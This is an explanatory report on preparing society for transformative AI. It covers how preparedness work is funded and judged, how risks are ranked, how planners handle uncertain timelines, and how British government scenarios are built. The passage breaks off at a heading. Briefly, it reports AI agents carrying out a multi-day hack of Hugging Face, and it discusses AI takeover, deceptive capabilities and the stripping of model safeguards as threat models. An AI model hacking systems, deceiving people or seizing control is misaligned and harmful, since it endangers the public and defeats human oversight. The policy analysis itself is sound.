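# Strategy and policy work to prepare society for transformative AI: how it is done and how to judge its effect

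## What preparedness work is and why its results are hard to see

Preparedness is the ability of governments, companies and other institutions to foresee, prevent, withstand and respond to the effects of artificial intelligence that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who do preparedness work try to build this ability by forecasting what such systems will be able to do, choosing which dangers to address first, drafting rules and emergency plans, and rehearsing the decisions that officials might one day face.

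They usually call the technology transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed one, which a technology can meet in any of three ways. AI systems might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that drives the change. They might be able to do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might itself drive the change. AI can therefore be transformative without being artificial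 general intelligence, a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. For example, a system that sped up science enormously but could do little else would count.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution exceeded that of the Black Death or the two world wars. He noted that people who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a far milder change. Policy circles use the term "transformative AI" even more loosely. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), some writers mean only the kind of change that came with electricity or the internal combustion engine. The difference matters for planning because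 a ministry that expects a change like electrification will think about retraining and safety standards, and may never ask whether its own procedures could keep up.

Preparedness draws on two kinds of research. Strategy research asks which outcomes matter, which futures are plausible and which goals to pursue, for example by estimating how soon transformative AI might arrive. Policy research takes a goal as given and works out the rules, institutions and plans that would serve it. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance invited both strategic analysis, on timelines and the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and policy proposals worked out "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers". The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* adds a stage between clarifying a problem and proposing a policy, in which researchers establish what means of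 governing the technology exist. Policy research can also change strategy, since strategists must look for another goal if no legislature would adopt the first.

### The 2016 case for funding the work

In 2015 hardly anyone funded this work. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few organisations that studied these risks, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. In 2016 Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a philanthropist should spend much more, because the stakes were very high, the risks received little attention from others and some useful work was already possible.

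He wanted technical research, along with policy work that closely resembles what the field does. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to consider different scenarios for transformative AI and determine how governments, companies and individual researchers should react in each. He also wanted them to work with AI researchers to identify signs that a particular scenario was becoming more likely. They could start with nearer-term questions, such as the misuse of drones and surveillance. His largest reservation was whether any of this could succeed. He thought the technology might be more than a century away, and that work on something so distant and poorly understood "could easily be futile".

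The argument for starting anyway relied on Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%.

Karnofsky admitted that the support was thin. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, leading AI researchers gave a median date of 2024 and a mean of 2034 for a 10% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions. Karnofsky suspected that they had answered without much thought. He put more weight on long conversations with three young researchers, all of them friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He listed the risk of an echo chamber among his reservations.

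Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that some of the foundation's early views, including this forecast, had felt radical and now looked accurate or even conservative. But the foundation was judging its own forecast, and a forecast of "at least 10%" is hard to get wrong. Some better evidence comes from Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, who had at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he conceded that people who expected rapid progress had predicted events much more accurately than he had.

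Karnofsky also feared that the work could backfire. He thought regulating the AI of 2016 would probably do more harm than good, by slowing useful systems or by driving research underground or abroad. People paid to think about the misuse of AI would have a reason to draw as much attention to it as possible, which might bring on such regulation and could also turn AI researchers against any discussion of risk. His remedy was to fund credible public analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts concluded that governments should stay out for the foreseeable future.

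In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI governance programme, still could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it by handing the lead to less careful states. Researchers call this kind of doubt sign uncertainty. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen named particular bills among the proposals they found valuable, including California's SB 53, which places safety duties on large AI developers. They remained sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

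### Who does the work now

Several kinds of organisation do this work in 2026. Government foresight units, small teams of officials who study long-range change, treat AI as one subject among many. Think tanks such as RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace write for policymakers. University centres do slower, more conceptual work; Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for instance, published the 2019 paper on the meaning of transformative AI. Independent research groups now do some of the thinking that funders used to do in-house. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving strategy researchers left in 2025, and Berger's letter described Forethought and METR as good places for that kind of work.

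AI companies employ such people as well. Allan Dafoe, who built up the Centre for the Governance of AI, left it for Google DeepMind, where he had already been advising the founders informally. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that an adviser has more effect inside a company because he understands the decisions its leaders face. But the adviser then works for one of the parties that the policy concerns, which matters when judging his advice.

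Money comes mostly from a handful of philanthropic funders, and one gives far more than the others. The *AI safety funder bulletin* of August 2026, whose figures are often best guesses from public information, puts Coefficient Giving's funding for the year at about $1 billion, Longview Philanthropy's at $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation's at $250 million. These sums cover AI safety of every kind, and laboratory research takes a large share. Coefficient Giving's own totals, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, are similarly broad, covering technical safety, security and the training of newcomers. They rise from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. Funding calls devoted to strategy and policy are much smaller. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, an autumn 2026 call for work on what countries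 other than the United States and China can do, offered around $10 million.

More funding may follow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that in September 2026 Berger expected AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned stock market listings. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies.

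Coefficient Giving sorts the work it funds into three groups, which Berger and Oehlsen call visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means knowing what AI systems can do and where the technology is heading. This includes tests of dangerous abilities, forecasts, journalism and most of what this field calls strategy research. Safeguards are measures that make the worst outcomes less likely. Some are technical, while others concern policy, such as national legislation, designs for international institutions, and if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a stated measure once its AI shows a stated ability. Capacity means people and organisations able to act when something major happens. Funding for it goes largely to fellowships, courses and career advice.

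The foundation has also changed how it finds projects. According to a notice on its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving closed its open call for governance work on 25 January 2026, and its staff would spend more of their time looking for critical gaps themselves. This gives a few grantmakers more influence over what the field studies.

### From research to harm avoided

Preparedness work does good only if four things happen in turn: someone produces an analysis or a plan, someone with power decides differently because of it, that decision leaves an institution better prepared, and the preparation averts some of the damage when trouble comes. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) described the first half of this chain in a simple model. Research produces assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insights or a shared sense of the risks. These assets help the people who later face the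 important choices, such as chief executives, generals or heads of state, to choose well.

The chain can break at any step. A ministry may praise a report and change nothing, a new agency may open without the staff to do its job, or a good plan may prepare for the wrong emergency. Even a sympathetic funder can struggle at the first step. Berger's letter describes a large gap between a high-quality theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety research and a plan for funding such work. If each of the chain's three steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, only one project in eight would avert any harm.

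A theory of change is a written version of this chain for a particular project, listing the steps by which an activity should produce its final effect. Open Philanthropy put it first among its criteria for judging applications to its governance call. It gives an evaluator something to check early. Coefficient Giving does not claim a single theory of change for AI as a whole, and spreads its money over work that seems useful in many futures. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means that no single result could show the overall strategy to be mistaken.

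Besides checking the steps, an evaluator needs to estimate what would have happened without the work. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. But it admits only 4–7% of applicants, and people who can pass such a hard selection might well have entered the field unaided. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share whose careers the programme changed, and the true share could be much lower. Karnofsky raised the same doubt about all of the foundation's efforts in 2016, when he acknowledged that AI companies and researchers might end up covering every important angle themselves and make those efforts superfluous.

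Evidence can usually show that preparedness work built capacity, but not how much harm it prevented. For example, after OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving had supported for years. The grants had helped to keep a competent investigator available until somebody needed one, which is a real gain in capacity. But OpenAI had a second investigator and could perhaps have found a third, and nobody can yet say how much harm the inquiry will prevent.

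The foundation's own list of achievements follows the same pattern. Berger wrote that for years he had struggled to state its track record crisply. In the summary they eventually drew up, his staff credited its global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives. For AI, they wrote that the foundation "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to define it. The health entry is an estimate of harm avoided, while the AI entry is about researchers and organisations, which come near the start of the chain.

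### Why a quiet record proves little

If a preparedness programme runs for ten years and no catastrophe happens, that is only very weak evidence that the programme worked. The outcome alone is therefore a poor substitute for examining the intermediate steps.

Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without the programme, and that the programme, if it works, halves this to 0.5%. Assume also that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the last. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if the programme does nothing, and 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, if it works. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees ten such years should multiply the odds that the programme works by 95.1/90.4, or about 1.05. Someone who gave the programme a 50% chance of working would raise that to about 51%. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten would take more than 450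 years without a catastrophe.

The programme in this example is still very valuable, even though its benefit is nearly invisible. It lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade from 9.6% to 4.9%. For an event that might kill millions, achieving that reduction would be among the best uses of money anyone has found.

The result depends on how high the risk was to begin with:

| Yearly risk without the programme | Yearly risk if it works | Ten quiet years without it | Ten quiet years if it works | Ratio |
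|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 5% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 1.72 |
| 20% | 10% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 3.25 |

Someone who believes that catastrophe is likely in any given year can therefore learn more from its absence. But a calm decade is also likely if the danger was never large. If the yearly risk was only 0.1% all along, the chance of ten quiet years is 99%. Compared with a 1% risk and a useless programme, a quiet decade favours the view that the danger was small by a factor of 1.09, slightly more than the 1.05 by which it favours the view that the programme worked. The gap is wider at higher risks. Compared with a 20% yearly risk and a useless programme, ten calm years favour the first view by a factor of about nine and the second by about three.

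A catastrophe would be stronger evidence about the programme than ten calm years, but neither would prove whether the work had succeeded or failed. In the first example, a catastrophe within the decade is about twice as likely if the programme is useless as if it works, so an observer who was 50% confident that it works would drop to 34% after seeing one.

Judging the work is harder in practice than in the example, because the real risk changes over time. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the dangers he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of the day, and in September 2026 Coefficient Giving still described transformative AI as something that "may arrive soon". On that view, the catastrophe could not yet have happened in most of the years since 2016, so its absence is almost no evidence of whether the work done in those years was effective. Evaluators have to look at the earlier links in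 the chain, where decisions, staffing and drills happen often enough to compare.

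## Choosing what to prepare for now and what can wait

A ministry or research group with a small staff cannot prepare for every effect transformative AI might have, so it must decide which problems to work on now and which to leave to people who will know more or have better AI to help them. That decision depends partly on how bad a problem could get, but also on whether acting now would make a difference. Even a grave danger can wait if nothing anyone does this year would help, while a dull question may need an answer now if governments are about to sign a treaty that will settle it for decades.

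### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argued that society should prepare for much more than losing control of AI. Their argument starts with research labour. The world's supply of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. They estimated that the research work AI systems could do grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

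More effort does not bring proportionally more technology. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and they find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a standard formula from growth economics to allow for both:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The paper uses a λ of 0.75 to account for duplicated research and a β of 2.4 to account for how much harder ideas become to find. When technology grows at a steady rate, that rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology would have to improve by 12.5% a year. Research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, rising about 600-fold in total over the decade. In the paper's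 conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own development, but research effort still rises ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. By the formula, that yields more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

Thinking is the only input in the formula, although research also needs laboratories, experiments and clinical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse answered that AI could reuse old data, simulate some experiments and design the rest extremely well, and they still thought a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. But in a footnote they described a less favourable model, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers help less and less because the remaining work is experiments that have to be run one after another. In that model, a ten million-fold rise in effort lifts technological growth to 19.6%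 a year. This is above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up, but the margin could vanish once ideas become harder to find. They conceded that on these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear". The forecast therefore depends heavily on how far thought can replace experiment, and much less on whether AI research effort grows fivefold or 25-fold a year.

Such speed would be dangerous because people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the decision had been made within 24 hours, it would have been quite different and much riskier.

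MacAskill and Moorhouse call the hardest decisions of such a period grand challenges. They define one as a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best outcome a civilisation could reach. Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons, dictators with completely loyal automated armies, the moral status of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and AI that makes public reasoning much worse or much better.

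### When better AI would come too late

One might argue that people should work only on the first of these problems, alignment, and leave the rest to later AI. If a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and the other problems will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them.

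MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches by hand for new drugs today helps only the patients who need them before that happens. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technologies that reshape human preferences, because these will probably arrive late, though they would like a few people to build expertise in them.

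The reasoning fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. A group trying to seize a country could use AI well short of superintelligence. If the group succeeded, it would control whatever superintelligence came later, and nobody else could use that system to restore the balance of power.

It also fails when the chance to act disappears before the problem arrives. Governments are writing the first norms on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Other measures take a long time, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a head of government.

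Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, and could agree in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to offer to share. But the winner would also have little reason to keep an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard.

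Early work can also affect how much later AI helps. In 2025, American and British civil servants who handled sensitive material could not easily use the most capable publicly available models. Changing procurement rules and training staff might let officials use good AI advice months sooner, which would matter a great deal if each month brought a year's worth of change.

In the newsletter version of Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse told readers that "a single-issue voter on AI" was probably making a mistake. Critics object that everything else depends on whether AI takes over. They say nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence even in principle, and that work on asteroid mining or digital rights is pointless if people cannot.

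The usual defence of working on challenges other than AI takeover is that the possibility of a ruinous outcome does not justify devoting all effort to preventing it. Suppose that this work is useful only if no takeover occurs. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90% should then value the work about a tenth as much as someone who puts it at 1%, since it matters in 10% of futures instead of 99%. Even so, there may be plenty worth doing on a neglected problem. The critics' stronger argument is that if the only way to avoid takeover is never to build superintelligence, then most futures in which people stay in control have no accelerated decade, and much of the other preparation is wasted. Whether to spread effort widely therefore depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled, which no rule for sorting challenges can determine.

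Critics also object to the paper's suggestion of slowing the intelligence explosion by starting it sooner. Faster progress in algorithms today would leave less room for a sudden jump later. But nobody knows how capable AI must be before it begins to improve itself rapidly, so the attempt might set off the jump it was meant to soften. Defenders of the idea accept that it would be reckless in that case. Planners should not act on this suggestion until someone can measure that threshold.

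### Planning without a date

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, reviewed the estimates available early that year. Language models drafted the report, and the researchers checked and revised it. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power centred on the 2030s. Some AI company leaders expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years. The report defines this as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

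The same survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. RAND interprets full automation as requiring businesses to adopt the technology as well as someone to invent it. The two medians are 69 years apart because the survey questions asked about different events. A planner therefore needs the date of the specific event a policy addresses. For biosecurity, that event is the arrival of the first system that can help make a weapon, and for unemployment benefits, it is employers replacing large numbers of staff.

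Estimates of when transformative AI will arrive have mostly moved earlier over the past five years, although a few forecasters have recently moved theirs later. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030. Nobody has a track record on this question, and Sarma and colleagues advise officials not to rely too heavily on any particular year.

Policies differ in how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a technique nobody has yet invented. These include hiring technical experts into government, learning to test AI systems, tracking what those systems can do, and maintaining forums for talking to other countries. Other policies make sense only under particular assumptions. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if transformative AI arrives early,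 and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense if it arrives late. Officials who choose such a policy should state the assumption and decide in advance what would make them reconsider.

Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. Even robust policies, the ones described as useful on any timeline, help only if the timeline is longer than they take to build, which is a reason to start with the quickest.

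The RAND report also sets out both sides of a common argument for planning around early arrival. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards and governments may regulate in a panic. If it comes in 2050, those who prepared early will only have acquired testing laboratories and skilled staff sooner than they needed them. The argument is that society should plan for the early date because being unprepared looks much worse than preparing too soon.

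However, money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones, and premature rules do damage that is hard to see because nobody can count the inventions people never attempted. Such rules can burden start-ups more than large firms, discourage open-source development and block defensive uses of AI. The argument from lopsided costs also justifies almost any precaution if pushed far enough. If preparing would avert a loss 100 times its cost should AI arrive early, it is worthwhile once the chance of early arrival passes 1%. If the loss is a million times the cost, the threshold falls to one in a million.

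Sarma and colleagues respond by favouring measures that help in many futures. This is sensible, but officials must still decide how much to spend on each measure. The lopsided-costs argument compares preparing now with never preparing, but the alternative is usually to prepare later. Whether to wait depends on how likely the danger is to arrive before later preparations are finished. A government can put off a stockpile that takes two years to fill if it can count on three years' warning, but not if the warning might come only six months ahead.

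Different policies should also respond to different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security policy on what AI systems have been shown to do, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Officials therefore need staff who can test new systems and access to those systems before release. Labour policy can respond to data on job losses, wages and productivity as it comes in. Investment in research, computing and talent should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and starting programmes wastes money and loses ground to rivals.

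The advice on investment is the least convincing of these. Government support for AI research may bring transformative AI closer, and whether that is wise depends a good deal on how much time remains to prepare. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for an American government that wants to keep its lead in AI, and they treat that lead as a benefit no matter when transformative AI arrives.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners drop the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if more than half of AI research becomes substantially automated. MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed almost the same marker as the second, the automation of half the labour of machine learning researchers, for the start of an intelligence explosion. But Sarma and colleagues warn against making the response to a threshold automatic. AI has already passed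 professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. They advise that crossing a threshold should oblige officials to review their plans, but should not dictate what they decide.

### Which dangers experts put first

Timing is little help in deciding which of several urgent problems deserves the most money. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on this question in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the panel judged how much harm each of 24 risks would do in the next five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy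 worldwide.

The experts expected that, if governments and companies carried on as they were, the most severe harm would come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could do mass harm through misuse, accident or misalignment. The experts gave them a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. They gave competitive dynamics, the pressure on rivals to release unsafe systems, a 16.6% chance, and gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance.

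The experts also assessed the risks in a world that adopts practical safety measures. Five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Competitive dynamics fell below 10%, which suggests that the panel thought feasible measures could do much to restrain a race. A funder looking for quick gains might start with competitive dynamics, while the other five risks need measures that nobody has yet designed or that experts consider impractical.

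The panel's percentages are less trustworthy than its ranking of the risks. Even with safety measures in place, the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would exceed 70%, but they are far from independent. For example, an AI that helps to make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The threshold for a catastrophe is also uneven, because a $100 billion loss is a much smaller disaster than a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They describe the figures as a summary of expert belief.

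The five-year horizon also favours problems that arrive early and leaves out the value of work on a distant problem whose solution depends on a treaty signed next year. A planner who followed the ranking alone would do no work on space law, although MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it one of the few areas where the chance to act is closing now.

### Institutions that set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in AI will. They reject the picture of technology advancing rapidly while institutions merely watch. They contrast their position with two others. One is technological determinism, common among heads of AI companies, which holds that superintelligence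 will overcome every obstacle. The other defends existing institutions and resists change for its own sake.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may find promising drugs quickly, but trials still take years. They would ask whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe, rather than conclude, as some people do, that little will change. They want to reform institutions, and they regard resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

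MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress that institutions are slow, but they worry that institutions will fall behind as AI changes the world regardless. Kapoor and colleagues think there is longer to adapt, because slow institutions also hold back much of what AI can do. Each view probably fits different problems. A hospital must change its procedures before it can use AI to cure patients, but a terrorist can use AI without a regulator's approval. It is therefore safer to delay preparing for problems that arise through ordinary adoption than for those that a few people can cause by themselves.

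Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to doing research on its own. They see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If that gap lasts, the accelerated decade will come later, or will start in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

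Planners can find practical measures for resilience in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes attempts to control which AI systems exist and who can use them from adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a given AI ability does once it has spread. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from building sea walls.

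Control over AI models will probably become harder to maintain as costs fall. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered similar performance for about a tenth as much. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. People who obtain a model can also often remove its safeguards cheaply.

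Society can adapt to AI by intervening at several points between the use of a system and its final effect. Suppose that a criminal uses AI to write emails meant to trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can restrict access to its secrets and train employees to spot such emails, so that fewer attempts succeed, which is defence. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief gains less, which is remedy.

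These measures work no matter who built the AI, and some would also work against human attackers, so many of them are good candidates for early investment. But their value depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. Compensation can repair a financial loss and a country can rerun a corrupted election, but nothing would remedy the permanent loss of control to an AI. Where recovery is impossible, planners have to put more weight on stopping the dangerous system from being built or released.

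### Sorting three issues

Biological misuse, job loss and the legal status of AI systems are useful cases for trying out these tests, because each involves some work that is needed now and some that can wait.

| Issue | Start now | Leave until later | Evidence that should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Pathogen monitoring, protective equipment, testing of new models | Design of treatments for particular engineered pathogens | A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen |
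| Job loss | Benefit systems that can expand quickly, retraining capacity | The size and length of extra payments | Layoffs, falling wages, rapid adoption by employers |
| Legal status of AI systems | Liability for what AI agents do, research on moral status | Lasting decisions on property or voting rights | A law or treaty about to set a precedent, a better theory of consciousness |

Preparing for biological misuse is urgent because the danger could arrive before the defences are ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that, without substantial defences, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. The Delphi study's estimates for weapons and cyberattacks also stayed above 10% even with safety measures in place. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues judged that AI models contained a great deal of knowledge about such sensitive subjects but could do little complex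 work in them unaided. A government that waited until a model could do such work would then need years to stockpile protective suits, install germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and build a monitoring network. These defences would also let society restrict AI less. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model may hinder terrorists, but Bernardi and colleagues note that it may also hinder students and the scientists who combat diseases. Work on treatments for particular pathogens is a better candidate for delay, provided that factories exist to make them, because AI may soon design them faster than people can.

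Job loss gives more warning, at least if it proceeds gradually. Sarma and colleagues found that AI had not yet visibly affected economy-wide statistics in early 2026, so a government can wait for labour data before deciding how much to pay displaced workers. But it needs to start building the systems to pay them now, because new unemployment insurance and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up. Sarma and colleagues also warn that AI might automate so many kinds of office work at once that retraining would not help workers find new jobs. An agreement to share the gains from AI may also be easier to reach early, while few people know whether they would gain or lose from it. If most income later goes to the owners of capital and land, they will have more to lose from redistribution and more power to stop it.

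If the legal status of AI systems is left undecided, the default of treating them purely as property may be hard to reverse, because the companies that own them will profit from it and could train them to deny having interests. The case for waiting is that nobody has an agreed test for consciousness, and later AI might help philosophers find one. Demonstrations of ability and labour statistics would not settle the question. The Delphi study gives little guidance, because its severity scale left out harm to AI systems. It told experts to adapt the column on human rights, and several said that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing. Granting rights too soon is also dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one vote per AI would hand power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest, and that wider freedoms could either ease a takeover or give AI systems less reason to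 attempt one. They recommend research above all. Liability is more pressing, because AI agents can already damage property and courts will have to decide who pays. Legislators could settle that for now with a liability law that expires after five years, without deciding permanently what people owe to AI systems.

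## Building scenarios that can test a policy

A policy that suits the future its designers expect may fail in a different one. Officials can look for such failures in advance by testing the policy against scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of plausible futures, not predictions. Scenarios are most useful under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or even on the list of outcomes, so officials cannot simply plan for the most likely one.

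The British government has built two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and civil servants, made the first in 2023 and replaced it in June 2026.

### From 32 futures to five

Staff at the Government Office for Science began in 2023 by choosing five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI but that nobody can predict with confidence. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) lists them: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The staff wrote down two plausible extremes for each factor, which gives 2⁵, or 32, possible futures.

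The staff removed implausible futures by checking whether each pair of outcomes from different factors could both be true in the same world. Planners call this morphological analysis. It saves work because five factors with two outcomes each produce only 40 pairs to check, and ruling out one pair removes eight futures at once. The checks left 13 futures. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the staff wrote a narrative for each. More than 70 experts contributed to the project.

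The five scenarios ranged from "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slow and investors lose interest, to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which one system may have become too capable for anyone to evaluate in all its uses. The staff wrote them all "policy off", meaning the British government takes no new action to shape AI. If a scenario already contained a successful regulator, a test could not show what a regulator would add. The staff also excluded mostly favourable futures, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

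Voting for the most informative scenarios does not guarantee an even spread. The staff scored each of the five scenarios from 1 to 5 on each factor, and none scored above 3 for global cooperation. An official whose policy relied on a treaty could not use them to test how it would work in a cooperative world.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the method but has six uncertainties. Job displacement is now separate from adoption, since companies can use AI widely without replacing many workers. The staff rewrote the evidence and all the narratives, and gave the new scenarios these scores:

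| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and a security score of 5 allows some malicious use. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, which spreads both the economic benefits and the means of attack. The staff added Augmented Growth, the most favourable of the five scenarios, to balance risks with opportunities.

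As in 2023, the scenarios include no British policy response, and the Government Office for Science declined to estimate how likely each one is. Officials can use them to identify conditions in which a policy would fail, but they need another source to judge how likely that failure is and how much to spend on preventing it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, offers four scenarios for the same year as a baseline for studying AI's effects. They differ in how far AI innovation advances or slows. Countries can easily share a baseline like this, but the pace of progress does not determine what happens to workers. In the British set, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, yet unemployment stays stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second.

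### Testing one policy in three futures

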